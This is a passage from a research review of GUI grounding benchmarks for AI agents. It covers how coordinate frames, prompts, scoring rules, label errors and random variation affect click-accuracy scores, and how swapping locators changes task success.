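| The Agent Company | Office work by agents | 0.42 |
| OSUniverse | Operating a desktop | 0.37 |
| OSWorld | Operating a desktop | 0.35 |
| VPCT | Physical reasoning from pictures | −0.28 |
| VideoMME | Questions about video | −0.35 |

Models that did better on desktop tasks than their general level suggested tended to do worse on questions about video and pictures. The five models that showed this pattern most strongly were all versions of Claude. One would expect the opposite if answering questions about images and operating a screen were the same skill. But the second component, which captures this pattern, was only borderline significant, and Epoch AI estimated missing scores from similar models. OSWorld and OSUniverse also test whole tasks, which involve planning as well as clicking.

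Missing scores are a problem in other fields too. *A Statistical Audit of Physical AI Benchmark Redundancy* (2026) found published results for 12 benchmarks too sparse to analyse and ran the missing tests. It then tried to predict scores on each benchmark from scores on the other 11, leaving out one model at a time and checking the prediction for that model. The same procedure would suit GUI grounding. One team could run a few dozen models on the usual broad benchmarks and two or three click tests. The results would show how many points off a prediction of click accuracy typically is, which a correlation doesn't show.

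### What training on screens does to general ability

General and GUI scores might even be negatively related if training a model to click made it worse at everything else. The specialists' low MMMU-Pro scores suggest such a decline. *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* provides a better test because it compares the agent with Qwen3.5-27B, the general model it was built on.

| Test | Subject | Qwen3.5-27B | Qwen-UI-Agent | Change in points |
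|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | College exam questions with images | 73.5 | 72.4 | −1.1 |
| RealWorldQA | Photographs | 83.1 | 83.1 | 0 |
| CharXiv | Charts | 76.8 | 77.7 | +0.9 |
| MathVision | Mathematics with images | 82.0 | 82.8 | +0.8 |
| AI2D | Diagrams | 91.9 | 91.1 | −0.8 |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge and reasoning in text | 86.0 | 86.5 | +0.5 |
| IFEval | Following instructions | 90.4 | 90.2 | −0.2 |
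| ScreenSpot-v2 | Clicking in everyday software | 96.1 | 97.5 | +1.4 |
| ScreenSpot-Pro | Clicking in professional software | 68.4 | 76.6 | +8.2 |
| UI-Vision | Clicking in desktop software | 46.6 | 70.0 | +23.4 |

The changes on the seven general tests average almost exactly zero, while the share of UI-Vision targets the agent found rose from less than half to 70%. Training for interfaces did not measurably reduce general ability here, and the large gain in finding targets can't be seen in the seven general scores.

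The training helped on some tests outside graphical interfaces. The agent's score on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests command-line work, rose from 41.1% to 50.1%. But the training also covered command-line use, so this is weak evidence that learning to use graphical interfaces improves other skills. On QwenClawBench, another test of agents, the score fell from 48.5 to 44.2.

The specialists did much worse on general tests, though the gap varied by test. UI-Venus scored 84.3% on diagrams and 75.3% on photographs, compared with 91.9% and 83.1% for Qwen3.5-27B. It scored only 32.4% on MMMU-Pro. It could still recognise what was in a picture and had trouble mainly with hard reasoning. It is unclear how much of this is due to interface training, because the specialists started from different base models and their developers may have cared less about keeping general skills. SeeClick's developers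 did try to keep them by mixing conversations about ordinary pictures into its training data.

All the general scores come from the MAI-UI Team, which has an interest in showing that its agent lost no general ability. The team reran every model in its own test environment, which makes the comparison consistent, but a specialist model may need different prompts to perform at its best.

### The case for one underlying ability

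General scores may well become better predictors of GUI scores. Most of the counterexamples involve specialist models, or general models from a time when few developers trained them seriously on screens. Once all the large developers do so, differences in that training should shrink. The remaining differences in GUI scores could then come from vision and reasoning, which broad benchmarks also measure. The correlation of 0.9 among the five general models in MMBench-GUI fits this view, though there are doubts about the lowest scores.

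General models have quickly caught up with GUI specialists. *POINTS-GUI-G* (2026) lists Gemini-3-Pro at 72.7% on ScreenSpot-Pro, compared with 59.9% for the specialist the paper introduces. *Mobile-Agent-v3.5* (2026) reports 72.9% for its own 32-billion-parameter specialist, about the same as Gemini. By autumn 2026, the leading Claude and GPT models scored far higher than the specialists on PointerBench.

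Studies of language models also support a link between general and GUI scores. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks and found that a single factor explained 75% of the variance. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) assigned each model one capability number and found that this number predicted benchmark scores well, although some models had clear specialities. Neither result is specifically about clicking, but general ability probably helps with that too.

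Epoch AI distinguishes two explanations for such a general factor. In a "deep" world, models have one underlying ability, and improving it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and scores rise together because developers work on all of them. Both would produce much the same correlations, but they differ in what happens when a developer trains only one skill.

The existing before-and-after comparisons seem to fit the contingent explanation better. Training Qwen-VL on screens produced SeeClick, which is far more accurate, and training Qwen3.5-27B on screens improved its clicking without changing its general scores. The deep explanation could still be partly right, because neither comparison tests whether a stronger general model needs fewer examples to learn clicking or copes better with unfamiliar programs.

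The cause of the correlation matters even to someone who only wants to predict scores. If the correlation exists because developers usually train both skills, it will fail for a model whose developer neglected one of them, and the general score alone won't reveal this. Grok 4.5 and Kimi K2.5 are also recent general models, and they did badly on PointerBench.

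## How prompts, coordinates and scoring rules change the results

On PointerBench, where Claude Fable 5 averaged 83.2%, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 3.1% and Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max scored 2.8%. When Sacco and colleagues rescaled the coordinates in the same answers, Gemini's score rose to 78.1% and Qwen's to 55.4%. Few settings matter this much, but prompts, image sizes, labels and the rule for what counts as a hit also affect scores. Many published comparisons between models depend on differences of about one point.

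### Answers in the wrong coordinate frame

The PointerBench prompt for general models specified absolute pixel coordinates on a 1024 by 768 screenshot and included the instruction "Do not return normalized coordinates." Gemini and Qwen mostly gave coordinates on a grid from 0 to 1000 anyway.

Suppose the target is a button 40 pixels wide and 24 high, with its centre at pixel (768, 192). On the 0–1000 grid, the centre is at (750, 250). A scoring program that reads these numbers as pixels places the click 18 pixels left of the centre, which is still within the button's width, but 58 pixels below it, which is a clear miss. The conversion takes two multiplications:

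*x* = 750 × 1024 / 1000 = 768

*y* = 250 × 768 / 1000 = 192

The screenshot is almost 1000 pixels wide, so the horizontal error is small everywhere. Vertically, each click lands about 30% farther from the top of the screen than it should. A perfectly aimed click would still hit a 24-pixel-high button if the button's centre were within about 40 pixels of the top edge. Such hits may account for part of the 3.1%, along with any answers that really were in pixels.

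| Model | Official score | After conversion |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 3.1% | 78.1% |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 2.8% | 55.4% |
| Qwen3.6 Flash | 1.5% | 31.9% |

After conversion, Gemini scores slightly above GPT-5.6 Sol's 77.7%. The three models had nearly the same official score, although one finds more than twice as many targets as another.

Sacco and colleagues keep the unconverted scores as the official ones because an agent should be able to execute the answers as they are. This is reasonable, since the prompt was clear and a program that executed these answers unconverted would have clicked in the wrong places. A model that fails to follow a plain instruction about format may also fail to follow other instructions.

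However, a developer would probably notice the problem within minutes and fix it with one line of code, so the converted score is more useful to someone choosing a model, provided that the model always uses the same frame. Some models, such as Gemini 4 in the study of small objects mentioned earlier, mix pixels with the 0–1000 grid. An answer such as (450, 300) is valid in both frames, and no program can tell which one the model used. Converting every answer therefore turns any that were already in pixels into misses.

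The choice of prompt also affected the comparison with specialist grounders. Sacco and colleagues ran each specialist with its own prompt and its own program for reading the answers, while the general models had to use a common format. This made little difference for the Claude and GPT models, which scored well in that format, but it put Gemini and Qwen at a disadvantage.

### The near-zero scores of GPT-4o and Claude 3.7

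The same fault might explain why GPT-4o scored 2.9% and Claude 3.7 scored 4.7% on the click test in MMBench-GUI. Wang and colleagues attribute these scores to a lack of grounding ability. They wrote detailed prompts for the closed models and a separate function to read each method's answers, so they knew that formats differ.

Other results for Claude 3.7 are hard to reconcile with a model that misses 95% of its targets. ByteDance's *UI TARS 1.5 7B*, the model card of a competing interface agent, lists Claude 3.7 at 28% on OSWorld's desktop tasks and 84.1% on WebVoyager, a set of browser tasks. An 84% success rate in a browser would be remarkable for a model that could hardly click, even though agents can sometimes use the keyboard instead. MMBench-GUI takes its Linux tasks from OSWorld, but Claude 3.7 completed only 10.3% of them with up to 50 steps. ByteDance's 28% is for up to 100 steps,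 but raising the limit from 15 to 50 had improved Claude's result by only three points, so the extra steps probably don't explain the gap between the two OSWorld results.

Image resizing is one possible cause. Claude 3.7 may have given coordinates for the resized image, as current Claude models do, while the scoring program treated them as coordinates for the full-size image. On a 1920-pixel-wide screen, clicks would then land at about 76% of the correct distance from the left edge, and would miss a 24-pixel icon unless it was within about 50 pixels of that edge.

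The case for a measurement fault is weaker for GPT-4o. The model also found only 6.6% of the basic targets in VenusBench-GD, which a different team ran, and general models of its time did badly on ScreenSpot-Pro too. GPT-4o was probably poor at clicking, whereas Claude 3.7 was probably better than its score. Plotting predicted click positions against true ones would show which explanation is right. The points would form a straight line if the coordinate frame was wrong, because that scales every click by the same proportion, and would scatter if the model couldn't find the targets.

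At least one other result in the benchmark looks like a problem with answer formats. OpenCUA-32B, a specialist model, found 80.9% of the Android targets from "advanced" instructions, which only hint at the element, but only 48.6% from the plainer "basic" ones. The 7-billion-parameter version did better with basic instructions, as expected, finding 94.1% of the targets compared with 74.7% from advanced ones. It would be very strange for the larger model to understand hints but not plain descriptions.

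### Prompts, reasoning and a second look

*ClawGUI* (2026), which describes a framework for training and testing GUI agents, reports that differences in prompt order, coordinate conventions, image resolution and sampling temperature (the randomness of a model's output) together shift reported accuracy by several points between implementations. With these settings fixed for each model, the framework reproduced 95.8% of official results across six benchmarks and more than 11 models. Most published scores therefore seem to be reproducible by someone who knows the settings. They aren't necessarily comparable, however, because each developer may have chosen the settings that suited its own model.

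Even a successful reproduction can differ from the published score by more than a percentage point. *Right Click, Wrong Box* (Yuan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) measured Qwen3-VL-8B at 93.1% on ScreenSpot-v2 and treated this as a match for the published 91.7%. Two teams' scores for the same model on ScreenSpot-Pro were much closer, at 54.6% in VenusBench-GD and 54.7% in *ConClick* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study of what wrong clicks hit.

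Even the order of the inputs can affect a model's results. Microsoft researchers who studied this for the company's Phi-Ground models say that a model given the instruction before the screenshot can use the instruction while processing the image, which it can't do if the screenshot comes first. The prompt used for testing can also differ from the one used in practice. The code repository for ByteDance's *UI TARS* models recommends a special grounding prompt for training and evaluation, which has the model output an action without any reasoning. It provides separate prompts for operating computers and phones.

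Reasoning can change which model looks better. With reasoning switched off on PointerBench, GPT-5.6 Luna scored 17 points below Claude Sonnet 4.6. At the medium setting, both scored about 72%. Sacco and colleagues compared individual answers and found that the low setting corrected 337 of Luna's 1,500 answers and made 49 correct ones wrong. For Sonnet, it corrected only 22 and made 49 wrong. They also limited answers to 2,048 tokens when reasoning was on and didn't repeat runs that reached the limit. A model that would have found the target with more tokens was therefore marked wrong. That may be the right rule for testing an agent that has to act quickly, but not for testing visual perception.

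Models can score much higher on big screenshots when they get a second pass at enlarged parts of the image. Zhang and colleagues' method ReClick first asks the model for a click. It then crops the area around that click and two other areas that the model's attention favours, doubles their size, and asks for a click in each. It picks one of the four candidates based on the probability the model assigns to it in the other views and how close it is to the other candidates. This raises the model's ScreenSpot-Pro score from 66.0% to 72.4% without changing its weights.

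ReClick raised scores by an average of 2.96 points over three benchmarks. Since ScreenSpot-Pro gained 6.3, the other two, MMBench-GUI and OSWorld-G, must have gained only about 1.3 points on average. This difference would make sense if ReClick helps mainly by restoring detail that is lost in very large screenshots. It also suggests that the effect of zooming on one test is a poor predictor of its effect on another.

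ReClick needs up to four passes over an image, which takes more time and money. Like the scores with tools discussed earlier, its result shouldn't be ranked against another model's first attempt. Publishing a model's scores with and without the extra help, as Anthropic did for Claude Mythos Preview, shows how much that help contributes.

### Faulty labels

A score also depends on the accuracy of the benchmark's annotations. ScreenSpot-v2 is a version of ScreenSpot in which 11.3% of the original samples were re-annotated to correct wrong boxes and ambiguous instructions. Some of these errors would not have changed a model's result, since a slightly misplaced box still accepts many good clicks. But errors on this scale could easily hide the difference between two models that both score above 90%.

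The corrected version still has faults. Yuan and colleagues found five items with probable annotation errors while examining missed clicks for another purpose. In one, the instruction is to switch the temperature display to Fahrenheit, but the box marks "Notifications". They looked at only a sample of the misses, so there may be more.

In MMBench-GUI's click test, the labelled element positions appear to be more reliable than the instructions. Wang and colleagues report that annotators agreed on more than 98.7% of the element positions in 536 screenshots. Claude 3.7 drafted the instructions, and reviewers edited about 35% of them and replaced another 4.3%. Typical problems were vague descriptions of position and wording that fitted several similar elements.

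### Clicks outside the box that work

Under point-in-box accuracy, a click is correct only if it lands on the one element that the annotator marked, so a click that would work can be scored as wrong even when the box is drawn perfectly. On many web pages, for example, a product's picture and name lead to the same page, and clicking a checkbox's label ticks the checkbox.

Yuan and colleagues proposed to judge a click by what it does. In their notation, *s* is the state of the interface, *p* a point on it, and *o*(*s*, *p*) the outcome of clicking there. The target outcome *o<sub>b</sub>* is the most common effect of clicking inside the annotated box *b*. The correct region is then

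*E*(*s*, *b*) = {*p* : *o*(*s*, *p*) = *o<sub>b</sub>*},

which can extend beyond the box or leave out parts of the box where a click does nothing.

They applied this definition to two web applications that they ran on their own machines: Gitea, where programmers store and discuss code, and Oscar, an online shop. A program opened each page in a browser, moved the pointer to a spot, recorded the page, clicked, waited for the page to respond and recorded it again. It classified the outcome as a new page, a new window, a request to change data, a dialog, a visible change or nothing. It blocked every request that would have changed something on the server, so each click started from the same server data. It made around 1,000 clicks per page in Gitea and 700 in Oscar.

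The box was wrong in some respect for 17.7% of the working targets in Gitea and 31.2% in Oscar, mostly because another element did the same thing. Yuan and colleagues then executed the clicks of three good grounding models:

| Application | Model | Box accuracy | Outcome accuracy | Rejected clicks that worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gitea | UI-Venus-1.5-8B | 82.3% | 84.3% | 20.5% |
| Gitea | GTA1-7B | 81.1% | 83.2% | 19.9% |
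| Gitea | Qwen3-VL-8B | 79.7% | 81.9% | 17.6% |
| Oscar | UI-Venus-1.5-8B | 91.3% | 93.0% | 34.0% |
| Oscar | GTA1-7B | 90.1% | 92.6% | 38.1% |
| Oscar | Qwen3-VL-8B | 90.3% | 92.3% | 29.7% |

About one in five clicks rejected for landing outside the target box in Gitea, and one in three in Oscar, still reached the intended result. Counting these clicks as correct raised overall accuracy by only about two points, because most clicks were already inside the box.

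The items with several matching elements suggest that the new rule is not simply more lenient. In 193 Gitea items, the instruction matched several elements that all did the same thing. The models often chose a different one from the annotator's, so their box accuracy was 28% to 35%, but their outcome accuracy was at least 90%. In another 301 items, the matching elements did different things, and the models scored only about 30% to 35% by either rule.

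The original instructions named an element's type and text, which may have made duplicates more of a problem than usual. Where two links had the same text, the instruction fit both, but only one was annotated as correct. Yuan and colleagues therefore had a language model rewrite every instruction as a natural request, such as going to a certain settings page. The share of rejected clicks that worked was then 14.3% in Gitea and 34.8% in Oscar, so the effect doesn't depend on the artificial wording. These figures are slightly less exact because about a tenth of the rewritten instructions in a sample were clearly unsuitable.

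Judging clicks by their outcome can also produce errors. In a check of 30 targets where box and outcome disagreed, 28 disagreements were real. One of the two false ones involved the "Delete" links for three different labels. The program treated the links as equivalent because they all opened the same confirmation dialog, but confirming would have deleted a different label in each case. The stricter box rule correctly rejects a click on the wrong link.

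### The audit of ScreenSpot-v2

A screenshot can't respond to a click, so Yuan and colleagues judged misses on ScreenSpot-v2 by eye. They collected the misses of 11 models: the three grounders above and eight smaller models with 3 billion parameters, seven of which they had trained themselves. The main sample contained 360 distinct misses, shown without the models' names. Two independent reviewers judged 60 of them and agreed with each other on 98%.

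Of the clicks scored as misses whose outcome could be determined, 6.4% would have worked. The share was 14.4% on web screenshots and about 1% on phone and desktop screenshots, where a control usually has only one place to click. The problem therefore mainly affects web tests, and probably has very little effect on ScreenSpot-Pro, which consists of desktop software.

Clicks on an equivalent element also made up a larger share of the misses for better models. They accounted for 20.6% of misses that involved at least one of the three strong grounders and 2.9% of those made only by the small models. Weak models make many other errors that would count as misses under any scoring rule. As models improve, those errors become less common, so clicks on an equivalent element make up more of the remaining misses.

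To correct a model's score, Yuan and colleagues add its error rate multiplied by the share of its misses that would have worked. GTA1-7B scored 93.40%, so it missed 6.60% of the targets. In the sample, 8 of its 30 decided misses were good clicks:

93.40 + 6.60 × 8/30 = 95.16

Across the 11 models, the correction ranges from 0.2 to 1.8 points. It reduces UI-Venus-1.5-8B's lead over GTA1-7B from 2.9 points to 1.7. Because GTA1-7B's correction is based on only 30 misses, its corrected score could plausibly be anywhere from 94.1% to 96.3%. The size of the error in any one box score is therefore less certain than the finding that box scores are too low.

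ConClick gives a lower estimate. According to Yuan and colleagues, it used a multimodal model as a judge and concluded that at most 6% of the clicks that hit a wrong element were valid alternatives. This is close to the 6.4% for ScreenSpot-v2 as a whole but far below the figures for web pages. The results can both be right, because the two studies used different samples and categories, and three of ConClick's four public test sets consist of desktop software, where duplicates seem to be rare.

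Most clicks scored as wrong are therefore real errors, but box scoring doesn't distinguish minor errors from serious ones. Zhang and colleagues mention an agent that is supposed to review an invoice and clicks "Pay now", which the benchmark scores the same as a click on an empty part of the page. Across ten models and five datasets, they found that about 74% to 88% of misses landed on another interface element instead of the background, a much higher share than random clicks would produce. In more than half of the examples that at least two models got wrong, several models chose the same element. This can happen because the element is easily mistaken for the target, but also because the label is wrong or the instruction is ambiguous, so these examples would be a good place to start an audit.

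### Differences of about one point

Corrections of one or two points matter because models' scores are often that close. Yuan and colleagues went through 29 recent papers that report ScreenSpot-v2 scores and found 58 comparisons between a new model and the strongest earlier one of the same size. The median gap was 1.15 points, and two kinds of chance variation are just as large.

A number called the seed determines the random choices made in training a model. Yuan and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model under two reward rules, with three seeds for each. One rule credited only clicks inside the box, and the other also credited clicks on equivalent elements. With one seed, the more generous rule gave a significantly better ScreenSpot-v2 score, and with another it gave a significantly worse one, so a researcher who trained only once could have reported either result as a finding.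 Averaged over the seeds, the rules were practically equal. Under a single rule, the score varied by up to 2.6 points depending on the seed.

The choice of test items adds more uncertainty. When two models answer the same *n* items and exactly one of them is right on a fraction *d*, the 95% margin of error for the difference in their scores is roughly

1.96 × √(*d*/*n*).

On 8% of ScreenSpot-v2's 1,272 items, one of GTA1-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B is right and the other is wrong, which gives a margin of error of about 1.5 points for the difference between their scores. Their scores differ by only 0.3 points, too little to show which model is better. UI-Venus-1.5-8B is clearly ahead of both, by about three points.

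The new model was ahead in 38 of the 58 published comparisons. In 21 of those 38, its lead was no larger than an effect that Yuan and colleagues found with one random seed but not with another. None of the 29 papers reported how much scores varied between runs on this test. The new models improved more on the models they were trained from, by a median of 4.0 points. Training for grounding therefore clearly works, though it is often unclear which team's training is best.

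More seeds and test items reduce chance variation, but they don't correct for valid clicks that fall outside the target box, because the scoring rule counts those clicks as wrong every time.

The gap between the best general models on ScreenSpot-Pro is less likely to be due to chance. GPT-6 Astra scored 92.7% and Claude Fable 5 scored 87.3% on its 1,581 targets. Even if the two had never missed the same target, *d*, the share of targets that only one of them hit, would be 20%, and the margin of error would be about 2.2 points, well below the 5.4-point difference. Different prompts or reasoning settings could still explain part of that difference.

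### Training on the test

A model trained on the test items can score well without being good at finding elements on a screen. There is little evidence on whether this has happened with GUI tests. Yuan et al. and Sacco et al. examined scoring and accuracy, but not whether the models had been trained on the test items.

Test screenshots could end up in training data, because ScreenSpot-v2 and ScreenSpot-Pro are public and developers collect screenshots from many sources. Wang and colleagues also took some of the iOS and web screens in MMBench-GUI from ScreenSpot-v2, so a model that had trained on the older test would have an advantage on part of the newer one. Good results on both are then weaker confirmation than they appear. The gaps between ScreenSpot-Pro and UI-Vision scores, mentioned earlier, are another possible sign of training on test data, though an ambiguous one.

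Newer tests can partly check whether models have merely memorised older ones. PointerBench is so recent that the models in its results are unlikely to have trained on its screens. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 both found about 82% of the targets in its professional applications, where a model that had merely memorised ScreenSpot-Pro should have done very badly. A smaller advantage from familiar items would not show up in this comparison, because the two tests differ in resolution and software.

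A stronger check would compare a model's scores on the old screens with its scores on new screens of the same kind and difficulty, created after the model's release. This is easiest for generated tests such as PointerBench.

### What a trustworthy score has to report

Yuan and colleagues recommend reporting outcome accuracy next to box accuracy for web items, several seeds, and a margin of error for the difference between models. The larger effects of formats and tools call for more details:

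- the exact version of the model, its reasoning setting and any limit on the length of its answers
- the full prompt, including the order of text and image
- the coordinate frame the prompt asked for, the one the model used, and the scores before and after any conversion
- the size of the image that reached the model, and whether the model could crop, zoom or run code
- the version of the test and any corrections to its labels
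- the number of answers that the scoring program couldn't read

A team that converts coordinates should also choose the conversion before it sees the test results, for instance by trying a few screens outside the test set. Otherwise it can pick whichever coordinate frame happens to give the highest score.

The importance of these details depends on the models being compared. If two small specialist models were trained on similar data, the random seed may determine which one scores higher. For general models from different companies, the coordinate frame, reasoning and tools can affect the results far more than chance.

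The raw list of clicks is the most useful thing to publish, because others can then apply a different scoring rule without running the model again. Sacco and colleagues released their models' answers to each example, and Yuan and colleagues released every prediction along with the outcomes of the clicks they executed. With such a list for Claude 3.7, readers could quickly check whether it had missed the buttons in MMBench-GUI or had found them but given their positions on a different scale.

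## Experiments that change one part of the agent or the screen

Researchers can measure how much accurate clicking helps an agent finish tasks by replacing only its locator, the part that turns a description of a target into coordinates. A click test doesn't measure this, even when it is scored correctly. A better locator nearly tripled the number of completed tasks when the old one could hardly click at all, but added only two to five percentage points to the completion rate when the old one was already decent.

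Other experiments keep the agent the same and change the screen or the request by removing the target, rewording the instruction or opening a pop-up in the middle of a task. Most static click tests include none of these changes, so a model can score well on the tests and still handle the changes badly.

### A person in place of the locator

The simplest way to get a near-perfect locator is to use a person, as Zheng, Gou and colleagues did in *GPT-4V(ision) is a Generalist Web Agent, if Grounded* (2024). In their agent, SeeAct, GPT-4V looked at live websites and described each action in words. When people carried out the described actions, the agent completed 51.1% of its tasks. It completed far fewer with the researchers' best automatic method, which used both the screenshot and the page's HTML.

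The result shows that grounding held GPT-4V back, but also how much better grounding could achieve. People rarely miss a button, so the remaining tasks, almost half, must have failed mostly for other reasons, such as a bad plan. This can be written as

*S* = *P* × *G*,

where *S* is the share of tasks completed, *P* the share that the planner would complete if every click landed, and *G* the fraction of those tasks that the locator's mistakes don't ruin. A better locator can raise *G* to 1 at most. After that, only a better planner helps. For GPT-4V on these websites, *P* was about 0.51.

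### GPT-4o with and without a specialist

In the higher levels of MMBench-GUI, agents carry out whole tasks from screenshots alone. The benchmark has 719 such tasks within a single application and 248 that involve several, on Windows, macOS, Linux, Android and the web. Wang and colleagues took most of them from existing benchmarks and removed those that agents were likely to fail for reasons outside their control, such as an unstable network or a required login. The results below are for a limit of 50 steps. Click accuracy is the locator's score on the benchmark's grounding test.

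| Planner | Locator | Click accuracy | Single-application tasks | Multi-application tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 2.9% | 9.35% | 3.68% |
| GPT-4o | UGround-V1-7B | 65.7% | 25.07% | 4.31% |
| GPT-4o | UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 64.3% | 26.60% | 8.78% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 64.3% | 23.02% | 6.00% |
| UI-TARS-72B-DPO | UI-TARS-72B-DPO | 74.3% | 25.33% | 7.96% |

With GPT-4o as the planner, using UI-TARS-1.5-7B as the locator raised success on single-application tasks from 9.35% to 26.60%, a factor of 2.8. With UI-TARS-1.5-7B as the locator, using GPT-4o as the planner instead of UI-TARS itself added only 3.58 points. Wang and colleagues conclude that grounding is the main bottleneck and that a stronger planner brings only marginal returns. (Their discussion gives GPT-4o's success rates as 6.13% alone and 17.50% with UGround, but these are scores on a measure that also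 rewards speed.)

The first comparison is convincing. The second is weaker evidence about planning than it seems, because the two swaps were very different in size. The first replaced a locator that missed 97% of its targets, while the second replaced a planner that ByteDance had trained to operate computers, and GPT-4o may not have been much better at that job. For a fair comparison, the second swap would have had to start with a planner about as weak as that locator.

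The average of 3.58 points also hides large differences between platforms:

| Platform | Tasks | UI-TARS-1.5-7B plans | GPT-4o plans | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows | 145 | 15.86% | 26.21% | +10.35 |
| macOS | 35 | 11.43% | 8.57% | −2.86 |
| Linux | 268 | 29.82% | 22.85% | −6.97 |
| Android | 116 | 31.58% | 42.24% | +10.66 |
| Web | 155 | 14.19% | 25.81% | +11.62 |

On Windows, Android and the web, the new planner added 10 to 12 points, about half as much as the new locator. The average is low mainly because GPT-4o did worse on Linux, which has the most tasks. Those tasks come from OSWorld, a benchmark on which ByteDance reports results for UI-TARS, so ByteDance may have tuned UI-TARS for this kind of task.

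The best pair completed fewer than 9% of the tasks that involve several applications. Wang and colleagues attribute most of these failures to poor memory between applications and to missing actions. Several agents, including UI-TARS-72B-DPO, had no command for switching browser tabs, so the team didn't run them on the 47 web tasks. UI-TARS-72B-DPO's average counts those tasks as failures. UI-TARS-72B-DPO and the pair of GPT-4o and UI-TARS-1.5-7B each completed just under 10% of the 201 tasks that both attempted. The pair's small lead in the average therefore comes from its command for switching tabs rather than from more accurate clicking.

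*Scaling Computer-Use Grounding via User Interface Decomposition and Synthesis* (Xie, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar jump from using its specialist model, Jedi, as the locator. The success rate of general models on OSWorld rose from 5% to 27%. These models also had very poor grounding without Jedi.

### Swapping one decent locator for another

Later experiments started with better locators. *Surfer 2* (Andreux, Bakler and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent from H Company that pairs a general planner with a specialist locator and uses another model to check the result before the agent may stop. The team ran this agent with different locators. In *BiGrounder*, Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026) kept GPT-4o as the planner and compared Qwen3-VL-4B with a version they had trained further to both find and describe elements.

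| Test | Planner | Weaker locator | Stronger locator | Success | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMBench-GUI, one application | GPT-4o | GPT-4o | UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 9.35% → 26.60% | 2.84 |
| OSWorld | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | UI-TARS 7B | Holo1.5 72B | 56.9% → 60.1% | 1.06 |
| AndroidWorld | o3 | UI-TARS 7B | Holo1.5 72B | 81.9% → 87.1% | 1.06 |
| WebVoyager | o3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | UI-TARS 7B | Holo1.5 7B | 94.7% → 97.1% | 1.03 |
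| OSWorld | GPT-4o | Qwen3-VL-4B | BiGrounder-4B | 40.2% → 42.8% | 1.06 |
| AndroidWorld | GPT-4o | Qwen3-VL-4B | BiGrounder-4B | 68.9% → 72.4% | 1.05 |

Within each row the planner stays the same, so *P* does too, and the ratio measures how much *G* improved. *G* nearly tripled in the first row and rose by 3% to 6% in the others.

These small gains could partly be due to chance. OSWorld has 369 tasks, so 3.2 points is about 12 tasks. If two versions of the agent got different results on a tenth of the tasks, the margin of error for the difference would already be about as large as the gain. On AndroidWorld, 5.2 points is only six tasks. Shi and colleagues ran each of their two locators three times, and the results varied by less than a point between runs. This makes their small gain more credible, but it doesn't show that the gain would be the same on other tasks.

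A large gap in clicking accuracy can make little difference to task success. On OSWorld, Surfer 2 completed 60.1% of tasks with Holo1.5 72B and 58.4% with the 7B version. On the basic instructions in VenusBench-GD, the larger model's clicking accuracy was almost 15 points higher. The two tests use different software, but many of the targets the smaller model misses seem to be either rare in OSWorld tasks or not essential to them.

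Agents can also recover from missed clicks. Andreux and colleagues estimate that even the best locators fail on 5% to 8% of elements. At that rate, 40% to 57% of ten-click tasks would include at least one miss. Surfer 2 still completed 97.1% of the WebVoyager tasks, so it must have detected and corrected most of its misses.

Variation between attempts mattered more than the choice of locator. When Andreux and colleagues gave the agent five attempts at each OSWorld task and counted the task as solved if any attempt succeeded, its success rate rose from 60.1% to 72.0%. They also report that small changes in prompt wording could shift accuracy by 5% to 10%. A developer who already has a decent locator may therefore gain more from better prompts, or from reliably choosing the best of several attempts.

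Andreux and colleagues themselves call the locator a bottleneck on AndroidWorld, where small targets and icons caused mistakes that led to further wrong actions. They are probably right about tasks of that kind. But the agent did worst there on tasks that involved several apps (37.5%) and tasks that required remembering or transcribing information (50%). These categories don't cleanly separate planning from clicking, since a task with several apps usually needs more clicks too, but a better locator wouldn't help an agent remember information from an earlier screen.

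*BiGrounder* also lists a much larger gap between two locators. With GPT-4o as the planner, UI-TARS-1.5-7B scores 19.1% on OSWorld and Qwen3-VL-4B scores 40.2%. Different test setups may explain this gap, because Shi and colleagues ran only the Qwen model and their own in these agent tests, and the other figures are older. The two locators find almost the same share of targets in a reworded version of the OSWorld-G click test, 64.2% and 65.3%. For GPT-4o with UGround-V1-7B, *BiGrounder* lists 32.8% on AndroidWorld, while Wang and colleagues measured 47.4% on tasks from the same benchmark. That difference of about 15 points for the same pair of models is several times larger than any gain from swapping two decent locators.

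The experiments support the view that grounding was the bottleneck for general models that could barely click, but they don't show that better grounding keeps raising success at the same rate. None of them uses the leading models of autumn 2026, which both plan and click well. For those models, *P* is probably the main limit on further improvement, except in work that depends on very small targets.

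### Targets that aren't there

In click tests, the target is nearly always on the screen, but an agent's target may be missing because its planner is wrong about what a menu contains or the page hasn't finished loading. On the notification settings page, the planner might request the "quiet hours" switch without first opening the gear menu. A locator that always gives coordinates would probably pick one of the dozen app switches, and the user would stop receiving messages from that app.

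OSWorld-G includes 54 impossible instructions, such as a request to open Firefox when no Firefox icon is visible. Xie and colleagues found that most models refused between 0% and 7.4% of them, while Gemini 2.5 Pro refused 38.9%. Jedi rarely refused, even though its training data included more than 2.6 million impossible instructions, made by pairing instructions with unrelated screenshots.

Later models have improved only unevenly. On the reworded version of the test, Shi and colleagues list GUI-Owl-1.5-4B at 29.6% on the impossible instructions, OpenCUA-32B at 7.4% and Qwen3-VL-4B at 1.9%. Their own BiGrounder-4B scored 0% on them but had the second-best overall score in the table, 69.5%. These instructions make up less than 10% of the test, so a model can fail all of them and still rank near the top.

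*Evaluating and Easing Hallucinations for GUI Grounding*, by Zhang, Jing and colleagues, presents GUI-HalluBench, a benchmark mainly about this problem. It has 2,000 examples, half on English screens and half on Chinese. In about 60% of them, the requested element isn't on the screen, and in the rest, the target is next to a similar-looking element, such as a tennis icon beside one for table tennis. A language model suggested the examples, and at least three people reviewed each.

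| Model | Type | Right element among look-alikes (English) | Absent target refused (English) | Right element among look-alikes (Chinese) | Absent target refused (Chinese) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
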